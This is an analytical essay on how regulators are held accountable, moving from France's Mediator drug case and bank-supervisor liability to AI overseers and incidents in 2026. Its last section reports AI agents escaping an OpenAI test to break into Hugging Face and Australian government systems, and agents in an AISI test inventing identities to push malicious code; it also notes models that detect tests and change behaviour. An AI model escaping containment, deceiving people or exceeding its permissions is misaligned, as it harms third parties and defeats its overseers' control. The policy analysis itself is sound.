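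The inspectors criticised ministers too, although a minister had commissioned the report. Three earlier audits had described the weaknesses of drug-safety monitoring. In 1999 an official committee rated Mediator's medical benefit as insufficient, yet the public health insurer kept paying for it for ten more years. The warnings that ended its sale came from outside the agency, from the independent medical journal Prescrire, the insurer's researchers and Irène Frachon, a doctor in Brest whose team published its hospital data in *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* (Frachon, Etienne and colleagues, 2010).

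Within days of the report, the health minister, Xavier Bertrand, told the Assemblée nationale that France could not keep the agency as it was. Both houses of parliament held their own inquiries, and a new law changed how France regulates drugs. A new agency, the ANSM, replaced the old one on 1 May 2012 and inherited the criminal case against it.

### How the courts fixed a date

A patient identified as Mme A. sued the state. In 2014 the administrative court in Paris held the state liable for any harm that Mediator had done her from 7 July 1999. She appealed for an earlier date, and the government appealed to pay less because Servier had misled it. The case reached France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État (2016).

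The judges first held that any fault by the agency was enough for liability, so patients did not have to prove a serious one. They based this on the agency's powers over medicines and the purpose of those powers. The Conseil d'État has applied the same test to the policing of medical devices.

The judges then asked when the agency knew enough that doing nothing became a fault. Mme A. relied on the minutes of a July 1995 meeting, in which a regional centre had noted that benfluorex was structurally similar to the appetite suppressants. The judges answered that a similar structure did not reveal how the body processed the drug, and that in 1995 the agency knew of no serious side effects and had already opened an inquiry. By mid-1999 the agency had reports of side effects and data on how much norfenfluramine reached patients' blood. The Tribunal administratif de Paris explained in a related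 judgment that inaction became a fault on the date of the commission meeting that discussed benfluorex.

The response lag from that day was ten years and almost five months. The choice of that day is slightly odd, because the commission's papers for the meeting left out the valve case. But the drug-safety unit knew of the case, and a court that holds the state liable avoids Bovens's problem of many hands. The 1995 ruling was more favourable to the agency, since the health ministry had classed benfluorex as an appetite suppressant that year.

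On the government's appeal, the Conseil d'État ruled that the state cannot reduce what it owes by blaming a body that works closely with it to provide a public service, but can do so by blaming a company it merely supervises. It sent the case back to the Paris administrative appeal court, which cut the state's liability by 70 per cent in August 2017, according to AP-HP's *Cour administrative d'appel de Paris, 04 août 2017, n° 16PA00157 et 16PA03634*. Mme A. received nothing, because an expert found that the drug had not harmed her.

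### The criminal trial

On 29 March 2021 a Paris criminal court convicted the agency of causing deaths and injuries through negligence and fined it €303,000. The judges held that the agency already had the information it needed in September 1998, according to Prescrire's *France's Mediator trial* (2021). The administrative courts had set a slightly later date. The judges also found that the agency had "seriously failed in its health policing mission", as quoted in pharmaphorum's *Servier facing €431m penalties in new Mediator judgment*.

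The fine was about 0.2 per cent of the ANSM's annual budget of roughly €143 million, so the conviction mattered more as a public judgment than as a financial penalty. The court also convicted a former head of drug evaluation and a former agency expert over their dealings with Servier, but it convicted no official for the delay itself.

Servier, the prosecutors and the insurers appealed, but the agency did not, so its conviction stands. The appeal court heard 69 witnesses over 99 days. In December 2023 the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) upheld Servier's conviction for deception and manslaughter. It also ruled that the company had obtained its authorisation and every renewal by fraud, a charge on which the first court had not convicted. It raised Servier's fines from €2.7 million to €9.2 million and ordered it to pay health insurers €415.6 million. The company announced a further appeal, according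 to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mediator Servier condamné en appel*. The fraud finding might have helped the agency argue that Servier had deceived it too, but the agency was no longer a party to the case.

### Suing a bank supervisor

People who lost money have found it almost impossible to sue financial supervisors. Peter Paul had about DM 131,000 deposited in BVH Bank in Germany. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, the supervisor investigated the bank in 1991, 1995 and 1997, and withdrew its licence only after the third investigation. Paul and two other depositors claimed damages from Germany, but the European Court of Justice ruled against them (*Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-222/02*, 2004). It held that EU banking law gave depositors no right to demand supervisory action or to claim for poor supervision, so long as they received the compensation required by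 the deposit guarantee rules. That compensation was capped, so someone with a large deposit could still lose much of it.

By the time of the ruling, most bank failures in Europe already seemed to lead to claims against the supervisor, according to *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor's liability after Peter Paul* (2005).

British law grants financial supervisors statutory immunity. The Bank of England supervised banks when the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) collapsed in 1991, and it was immune from damages unless it had acted in bad faith. BCCI's creditors therefore could not sue for negligence. They had to allege misfeasance in public office, which meant proving bad faith amounting to dishonesty, according to Investment Executive's *BCCI liquidators drop case against Bank of England*. The Financial Conduct Authority's immunity has a further exception, for breaches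 of human rights.

In 2000, in *Three Rivers District Council and Others v Governor and Company*, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let the BCCI creditors' case against the Bank of England go to trial. It accepted that officials could be liable if they were recklessly indifferent to whether they were breaking the law and causing loss. The trial began in January 2004. The creditors' opening speech lasted 80 days and the Bank's 119, according to Birmingham Post's *Deloitte lawsuit over failed BCCI*. In November 2005 Deloitte, the liquidator, abandoned the £850 million claim after 12 years and about £120 million in legal bills, and agreed to pay £81.5 million of the Bank's costs, as The Independent reported. The judge then exonerated the Bank and 22 of its present and former staff, according to the Bank of England (2006).

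He was judging an accusation of dishonesty. The newspaper column *Jeremy Warner's Outlook* argued that the claim should never have come to court, but that the Bank could "reasonably be accused at least of negligence", a charge no court could examine.

### For and against immunity

Supporters of immunity worry most about defensive regulation, in which a supervisor that fears lawsuits does whatever is easiest to defend in court. The inspectors who investigated Mediator found that the agency was held back by fear of lawsuits from drug companies, which could sue as soon as it withdrew a product. Most patients did not know until 2010 that the drug might have harmed them. Immunity from patients' claims would have removed the only legal risk of leaving Mediator on sale. Immunity from companies' claims for damages might have made the agency more willing to act, although Servier could still have asked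 a court to annul a withdrawal.

The cost to the public is a stronger argument for giving immunity to bank regulators than to drug regulators. A bank's failure can cost thousands of depositors their savings on the same day, and the BCCI claim alone was for £850 million. By July 2026 Servier had offered €293.4 million to 4,549 patients. Even if the French state owed 30 per cent of that, its share would be about €88 million. Three Rivers also shows that immunity with one exception does not prevent expensive litigation. The creditors sued under the exception for 12 years because they had no cheaper claim to make.

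The Mediator judgments give good support to the argument that the firm is the main wrongdoer, and the 70 per cent reduction puts that argument into practice. This works for victims when the firm can still pay. Servier could, and it covered or reimbursed all but one of the 67 cases in which the compensation office agreed to pay in its place. BCCI was insolvent, so its creditors had good reason to pursue the supervisor. Under the French rule, they would have recovered only the state's share of the damage. Governments can also pay victims without admitting liability, as the UK did for LCF's bondholders.

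Opponents of immunity point out that it leaves victims uncompensated. That was true of BCCI's creditors, who Warner estimated were more than £100 million worse off after suing. The state's liability has mattered less to Mediator's patients than the compensation office, where they could claim without proving negligence.

The other objection to immunity is that nobody tests the regulator's account under oath. Three former governors might have given evidence in the BCCI trial, but it ended first, and it concerned only the narrower question of dishonesty. In France, the agency had to answer for ordinary negligence in two sets of courts. The courts were slow, and the criminal verdict came more than 11 years after Mediator left the market. The Conseil d'État also relied on the inspectors' report for its account of what the agency knew in 1995. The inspectors had concluded within six weeks that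 the agency should have acted by 1999, but they could not order the state to pay anyone.

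## AI institutes and AI regulators in December 2026: their powers and who checks them

The French state was held responsible for harm from the drug Mediator because its drug agency had the power to suspend the drug and left it on sale. Few AI overseers have such a power. AI institutes in the UK and the US test frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but only by agreement with the companies that build them. The EU's AI Office gained the power to fine those companies and order them to withdraw a model only on 2 August 2026. A fair review of whether an overseer acted too late therefore has to start with what the law allowed it to do at the time.

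| Overseer | Legal basis | What it can make a company do | Who can examine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Part of a government department, with no statute of its own | Nothing | Select committees, the National Audit Office |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A Commerce Department decision, with no statute of its own | Nothing | The department's inspector general, the GAO, Congress |
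| EU AI Office | The AI Act of 2024 | Hand over documents, open a model to testing, reduce risks, withdraw a model, pay fines | The European Parliament, Court of Auditors, Ombudsman and courts |
| California | SB 53, a 2025 law | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, pay fines that a court imposes | The state legislature, auditor and courts |
| New York | The RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same | The state legislature, comptroller and courts |

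### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Its forerunner, a taskforce, started with £100 million of public money. Staff test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or attack a computer network, and companies often let them do so before release.

In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI's expertise but stressed that it "is not a regulator". They wrote that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, or that a company will act when AISI thinks a model is less safe than the company does. Voluntary cooperation also gives AISI a reason to soften its public criticism, because a company that dislikes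 a published finding can decline to share its next model.

AISI's staff can still fail in the work they control, by testing for the wrong abilities, being slow to report a worrying result or not warning ministers. If they gave a clear warning and no one acted, the fault would lie with the company, or with the ministers and legislators who had left AISI without powers.

AISI is part of a government department, so its staff are civil servants, who by convention speak to select committees on behalf of their ministers. The head of AISI can therefore refer a hard question to the minister, whereas the head of the FCA answers to MPs for the FCA's own decisions. The National Audit Office can study AISI but is not required to.

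It is also less clear than before which committee should do the questioning. After a new prime minister took office in July 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took up a post split between the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In September the chairs of the Commons science and business committees wrote to Narayan about AI within 12 days of each other. Scrutiny by both committees is better than scrutiny by one, provided that neither assumes the other is following up.

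### How Parliament has examined AISI so far

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported on the institute in May 2024, when it was about six months old. The MPs found that it had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, which was meant to be a focus of its work (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). They asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access, in breach of an agreement made at an international summit the previous November. The report was the committee's last before a general election, according to Wired-GOV's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*.

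The business committee's new report still listed the lack of a legal right to model access among the gaps in British law. AISI could not close that gap itself, so ministers and Parliament are responsible for the delay. Counted from the 2024 report, the delay had reached almost 30 months when the new report came out.

The closest thing to a full examination of AISI took place on 13 October 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) lists three panels. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic first described the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to that evidence and described how they work with AISI. AISI appeared last, with senior officials. MPs could therefore compare AISI's account with those of the companies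 whose models it tests, which the MPs who questioned the Information Commissioner about the Afghan leak could not do. But with three panels in one sitting, the committee had little time to examine any single decision.

Letters are quicker but yield less. In a letter to Narayan on 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked what reporting rules applied to a July incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister who had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while staying on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what assessment the government had made before allowing it.

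When the business committee's chair asked about regulation that month, Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" and did not mention a bill. A committee can demand an answer from a minister, but it cannot force the minister to make a decision.

MPs also face a technical obstacle. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) applies Bovens's definition of accountability and five other tests to six forms of AI governance. He rates the FDA's regulation of AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because most of the devices are narrow systems that its reviewers can still assess. For frontier models he thinks disclosure is no longer enough, because recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour. Rost says the ratings are his own judgement, but the problem with testing affects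 anyone who reviews AISI. An auditor with all of AISI's files could establish when staff learned of a danger and how soon they reported it, but would find it much harder to judge whether they had run the right tests. An outsider will therefore find it easier to prove that AISI was late than that its effort was misplaced.

### What British committees want instead

*Guardrails for growth* lists ten gaps. Four concern information: access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, safety evidence before release, and mandatory incident reporting. Three concern control over what companies do: a power to restrict or halt a model, rules on training and internal use, and safeguards for irreversible releases, such as publishing a model for anyone to download. The other three are definitions of acceptable risk, liability for harm, and whistleblower protection.

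The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed these changes to control companies, but some would also make the overseer easier to judge. Compulsory incident reports would give reviewers a date from which to measure its delay in responding. With the power to halt a model, it could no longer excuse inaction by claiming that it had no means to act. A definition of acceptable risk would give reviewers the standard they need to judge whether an intervention was misplaced. The committee wrote that judgements about acceptable risk must rest with the government, "accountable to Parliament".

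The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws members from both houses, reported on 14 September. It focused mainly on existing harms, such as sexualised deepfakes, facial recognition in public places, and the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect ethnic minorities. It found that many regulators deal with AI but no single body coordinates them, and it called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that this regulator would cover the entire AI supply chain. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the committee's 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers and the organisations that use their systems, and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions.

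To satisfy both committees, a regulator would have to watch for rogue AI agents and biased hiring software. The Lords inquiry into British regulators found that long lists of unranked duties make a regulator's job unclear, and this regulator could defend neglecting either one. Parliament could avoid this by ranking the duties, or by leaving discrimination and privacy to the Information Commissioner and the equality regulator, though the human rights committee thinks the present division leaves gaps.

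The committee can compel documents and witnesses and appoint specialist advisers, but it would be of limited use for reviewing individual decisions because its terms of appointment, printed in the report, exclude "consideration of individual cases". Someone else would have to trace one company's file through the regulator, as Gloster did with London Capital and Finance.

A peer also pressed the government in a Lords debate on 4 June, quoting the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society and regards the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The government has not yet committed to a regulator. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), it wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a British AI law, and plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency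 to secure that agreement. AISI may therefore remain without powers for at least another year.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so its enforcement decisions are legally the Commission's. The AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest apply to makers of models that pose a "systemic risk", who must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the office. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk.

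For the first year the Commission could not punish a breach of those duties. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's proposed amendments of November 2025, known as the digital omnibus, mainly concerned high-risk uses of AI and did not change the start date for these powers. A reviewer therefore could not fault the office for not enforcing the duties before 2 August 2026, although the office could have been slow to study what companies were reporting before then.

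Under the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk. An alert gives an unusually clear date for when the office was warned. The FCA had nothing comparable when callers warned it about LCF.

The office is a single enforcer in Brussels, so no national authority can hold up a case against an American company that has its European head office in its country, which was one of the problems the EU had with Ireland. This design creates another problem, because national authorities cannot outvote the Commission the way they outvoted the Irish regulator over WhatsApp. They can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model, and they advise it through a board.

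The European Parliament can also question the responsible commissioner, and the Court of Auditors can audit the AI Office's performance. In 2024 the Court criticised how the Commission had coordinated investment in AI, but that audit did not cover the supervision of companies. The European Ombudsman could go further than Emily O'Reilly did in the Irish case, because the AI Office's files belong to the Commission. O'Reilly could look only at what the Commission knew about another body's work. But the Ombudsman can only recommend a remedy.

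EU courts help the companies more than the public. A company can challenge its fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. Someone who thinks the office has done too little can sue the Commission for failure to act, but must first ask it to act, wait two months, and normally show that it owed them a decision. Few people could show that, since the Act gives the right to complain about a model's maker only to businesses that build products on the model. Victims could claim damages from the EU, but they would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law, whereas in the Mediator case any fault by the agency was enough.

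The EU AI Act also requires the Commission to review the AI Office by 2 August 2028. The Commission must assess how well the office works and whether it needs more powers and resources, then report to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Because the date is fixed, the review doesn't depend on a scandal to prompt it. But the office is part of the Commission, so the Commission will be judging its own department when it decides whether any slowness came from bad management or a shortage of powers.

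### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the measurement agency of the Commerce Department. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in 2025. Like AISI, it tests models by agreement with their makers, but its budget is much smaller. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024.

A commerce secretary created the centre, and another could close it without a vote in Congress. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). It was one of 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*,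 2026).

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for developers to take part in national security assessments and ruled out compulsory licensing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The same article reports that in June officials elsewhere in the department wrote to Anthropic requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Such an order limits who may receive a model abroad, which is an indirect way to deal with weak safeguards at home. The 2018 law on export controls exempts these decisions from most of the court review that other agencies face, so the department's strongest power over frontier AI is also among the hardest to challenge.

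The Commerce Department's inspector general can audit both CAISI and the export control office, and the GAO can review them for Congress. The president appoints this inspector general with the Senate's consent, unlike the one at the Federal Reserve. A $50 million bank loss requires an inspector general to act, but no similar rule exists for AI. The inspector general and the GAO could both lawfully choose not to review the government's handling of an AI incident, however serious it was.

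### State laws

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour limit for incident reports and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The sponsors of the federal FRONTIER bill also name an Illinois law, SB 315, as closely related.

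Under the California law, the emergency office could learn of a dangerous model within a day but would have no authority to stop anyone from using it. If it received the report in March and the harm came in April, its response lag would be zero because it had no power to intervene. A reviewer could ask only whether the office had passed the warning to someone with more authority, and whether the attorney general had sued over any breach of the duties the law imposes.

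### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give the federal government the power the states lack. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and receive incident reports. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private verifier, called an independent verification organization, to assess whether they keep catastrophic risks acceptably low.

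The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", subject to checks.

| Event | Check in the bill as introduced |
|---|---|
| The Secretary issues a provisional order | Congress gets a copy within 3 days. The company can ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses after 45 days at most. |
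| The Secretary issues a final order | The Secretary must publish it with reasons. The company can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The order lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. |
| A verifier reports an imminent danger and the Secretary issues no order | None in the section on emergency orders |

The last row matters most for late intervention. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that a verifier that judges the risk to be imminent must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but makes the final decision alone. A reviewer would therefore have an exact date from which to measure any delay, and having one responsible person would remove Bovens's problem of many hands. But the bill gives no one the job of asking what the Secretary did with the referral.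 The Secretary must report to Congress twice a year on the use of the emergency power, and the reports must cover every order, hearing and lawsuit, but not referrals that led to no order.

The courts would probably not intervene if the Secretary failed to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case about the FDA, the Supreme Court ruled that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action. Courts could more easily enforce the bill's fixed deadlines, such as the 180 days that the Under Secretary would have to issue the main rules. The bill makes the emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised orders, but if the Secretary hesitated, no other federal agency could restrict a model on those grounds.

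There is a good argument for this lopsided design. A suspension based on a prediction could cost a company billions of dollars, so the company needs a quick way to contest it. Requiring the Secretary to explain every decision not to act might also lead the Secretary to suspend models just to be safe. But a private report of inaction to the same congressional committees would add little pressure to suspend, and the bill already allows a classified annex for sensitive material.

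The sponsors' summary includes no inspector general for the new office and no expiry date that would force Congress to reconsider the law. Since the office would sit in the Commerce Department, that department's inspector general could audit it, but would not have to. The Under Secretary would both set the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and review them every year. The GAO would have to report annually on how many private verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are of the industry. It would not have to assess the Under Secretary, who would license them.

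Private verifiers would be nearly immune from lawsuits. A victim could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Federal law already shields the government from most claims over how officials use their discretion. The verifiers' immunity might make them more willing to report bad news, since a company could not sue them for lost sales if those counted as a loss arising from a catastrophe. But courts would also rarely examine a verifier that had missed the danger.

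The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and would let the Under Secretary raise that threshold but not lower it. Better training methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, so a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The Under Secretary would then have to ask Congress for a new law to cover it, and could truthfully tell any later review that the office had lacked the power to act.

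The bill would also limit the states' powers more than its first draft did. That draft, from early June, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would bar states, with no time limit, from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive developers' reports and sue over breaches of the federal rules. But states could no longer enforce tougher rules of their own in those areas, so they could not use such rules to make up for a slow federal overseer.

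FRONTIER relies on emergency orders instead of approval before release, which would affect whose complaints a reviewer hears. Companies waiting for approval have good reason to protest when a regulator is slow, as drug makers did over the FDA's slow approvals. Under FRONTIER, a company could sell a model until the Secretary stopped it, so a slow regulator would inconvenience nobody in the industry, and the people at risk might not know that a verifier had sent a warning. Failing drugs stayed on sale for years under the same conditions.

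## The AI incidents of 2026: what the overseers knew and could do

In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) escaped an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not told them to attack anyone. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion several days before OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

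Two more incidents soon came to light. OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and found that one of its models had got into four Australian government systems in June, including one that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 28 July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its own tests were targeting real people and organisations.

| | Hugging Face | Australian government | AISI's own test |
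|---|---|---|---|
| The agents acted | 9–13 July | 18 June | 25–28 July |
| Those running the agents noticed | 18–19 July | Mid-August | 28 July |
| The organisation affected knew | By 13 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from an OpenAI email | Before AISI published, when AISI told GitHub, a site for sharing code |
| The public knew | 16 July, and of OpenAI's part on 21 July | By 24 September | By 6 August |

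The Hugging Face dates come from Rescana's *OpenAI autonomous agent exploits Hugging Face data pipeline* and the Australian ones from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). No overseer discovered either of OpenAI's incidents. Hugging Face found the first with its own monitoring system, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and OpenAI found the second.

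### What each public body did

For most of these bodies, nobody has published a start date for measuring the response lag. The table uses 21 July, when OpenAI gave its first account of the Hugging Face break-in, as the latest possible start date.

| Public body | When it knew | Power at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | July | Criminal investigation | Became involved |
| UK ministers and AISI | 21 July at the latest | None over frontier AI companies | Ministerial statement on 7 September |
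| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 21 July at the latest | Data protection law | Monitoring |
| EU AI Office | 21 July at the latest | Orders and fines from 2 August, if the AI Act applies | Had not clarified by August whether it applies |
| US Commerce Department | 21 July at the latest | Voluntary testing, export controls | No public order against OpenAI |
| California | 21 July at the latest | Lawsuits against developers | Sued OpenAI on 16 November |
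| Services Australia, which runs Medicare (June breach only) | 11 September | None over AI companies | Contacted OpenAI on 22 September |

*OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an automatically written entry in the OECD's incident database, mentions the FBI's involvement but gives no date for it.

In Britain, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on 4 September, more than six weeks after OpenAI's account. She asked about reporting rules, voluntary commitments and how confident the government was in companies' own safety tests. She did not ask about AISI's incident, although it had been public for a month.

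In a written statement to Parliament three days later, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed AISI alongside OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported incidents. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological security and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents with AI agents. He did not propose a duty for companies to report incidents, or mention when the government had first heard of any of the incidents. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that an MP had already asked ministers in March how AISI would receive systematic information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure.

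Narayan also told Parliament that existing security advice, together with comprehensive monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. If he is right, Britain may need new technical standards less than it needs someone who can enforce the existing ones.

The Information Commissioner's Office told Reuters it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic and monitoring developments, according to IT Pro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

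Existing law puts much of the burden on the organisation that was attacked. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the international law firm HSF Kramer, explains that the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive gives the organisations it covers 24 hours to send an early warning of a significant incident, 72 hours to submit a notification and a month to file a final report. Data protection authorities may also examine the victim's security, regardless of who or what attacked it. Overseers can rely on such reports only if the victim notices the attack, as Hugging Face did and the Australian government did not.

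OpenAI sent its five-paragraph warning to a public Services Australia inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and nearly four weeks after the company found it. Staff read the email the next day, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September and contacted OpenAI a week later. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September.

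The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI has accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The government took 11 days after reading the email to ask OpenAI for details, which was a much shorter delay but still slow for a report that an outside model had got into a government server.

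California has taken the strongest legal step so far. Its lawsuit of 16 November alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state sued 118 days after OpenAI gave its account. That is a reasonable time to build a case, but a dangerous test would have to be stopped much faster. Because California is the plaintiff, the court will have little reason to ask whether the state's own officials should have acted sooner.

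### Whether OpenAI had to report to the EU

Lawyers and industry groups disagree about whether the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents covered the break-in. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably did not. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the reporting duty applies to makers of models already on the market. The break-in involved an unreleased model in an internal test.

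*After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology firms, points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. It concludes that OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents with it.

Both may have their facts right, because more than one model was involved. They differ over whether the reporting duty still applies when a company tests its released model internally. The objection that companies would then have to report every odd laboratory result hardly applies to an attack on another company. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had not planned one.

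The AI Office could not have fined OpenAI in July under either reading, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August. But it did not need those powers to explain what companies had to report. Küsters asked the Commission to settle the question through guidance or its code of practice for AI developers. If the question is still unsettled when the next such incident happens, the AI Office will be to blame for the delay.

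### AISI's own incident

AISI had no power over OpenAI but fully controlled its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to pressure a volunteer programmer's project into accepting malicious code, but a human reviewer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm.

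AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. But the agents had been active since 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring was not designed to watch tests as they ran. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the models' filters against misuse. It admitted that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

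AISI had the information to do so. In May it had published tests showing that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were improving faster still. Counted from the end of May, AISI took about eight weeks to respond. But OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in came out only four days before AISI's agents began misbehaving, which left little time to redesign a test. AISI also stresses that its agents had not escaped, because it had allowed them onto the internet, so the two cases were not identical.

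AISI's best defence is that it exists to discover such behaviour before more capable models reach the public, and that tightly restricted tests reveal less about what a model can do. But the people the agents tried to deceive had not agreed to take part. AISI now plans live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, neither of which would stop it from testing dangerous abilities.

AISI investigated itself and published the results. It also said it intended to have METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, though the two were still discussing its scope. Federal Reserve officials also chose their own reviewer, Starling, to examine their supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. METR's review will be more useful if its scope includes why AISI kept the internet access for so long, as well as what the agents did with it.

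Parliament was slower to question AISI. In July the business committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 7 September the committee's chair wrote to AISI's director to complain that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months and that AISI had then offered a date when MPs were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI was dealing with its incident for part of that time, which may explain some of the delay. It gave evidence on 13 October, 11 weeks after the incident. According to the committee, senior officials admitted there that the government had not decided how or when it would act on AI safety.

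In Australia, ministers released OpenAI's email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to report delays and worries among officials in Canberra. An official review could also question the people who wrote those messages.

### Rules that start at release

By Narayan's account, all of the summer's incidents arose in testing or development, but most AI oversight focuses on a model's release. The EU's duties apply mainly to models on the market, AISI tries to test models before the public gets them, and the voluntary American framework of June 2026 gives the government access up to 30 days before release. Even a perfect check around release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model involved had not yet reached that stage.

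This supports a charge of misplaced intervention, but release is a sensible place for a check. A released model may have hundreds of millions of users, some of them malicious, while a company can stop an internal test at once if it notices a problem. Checking only internal tests would leave more people unprotected than checking only releases. The charge is that the rules left out a danger, and legislators wrote most of the rules.

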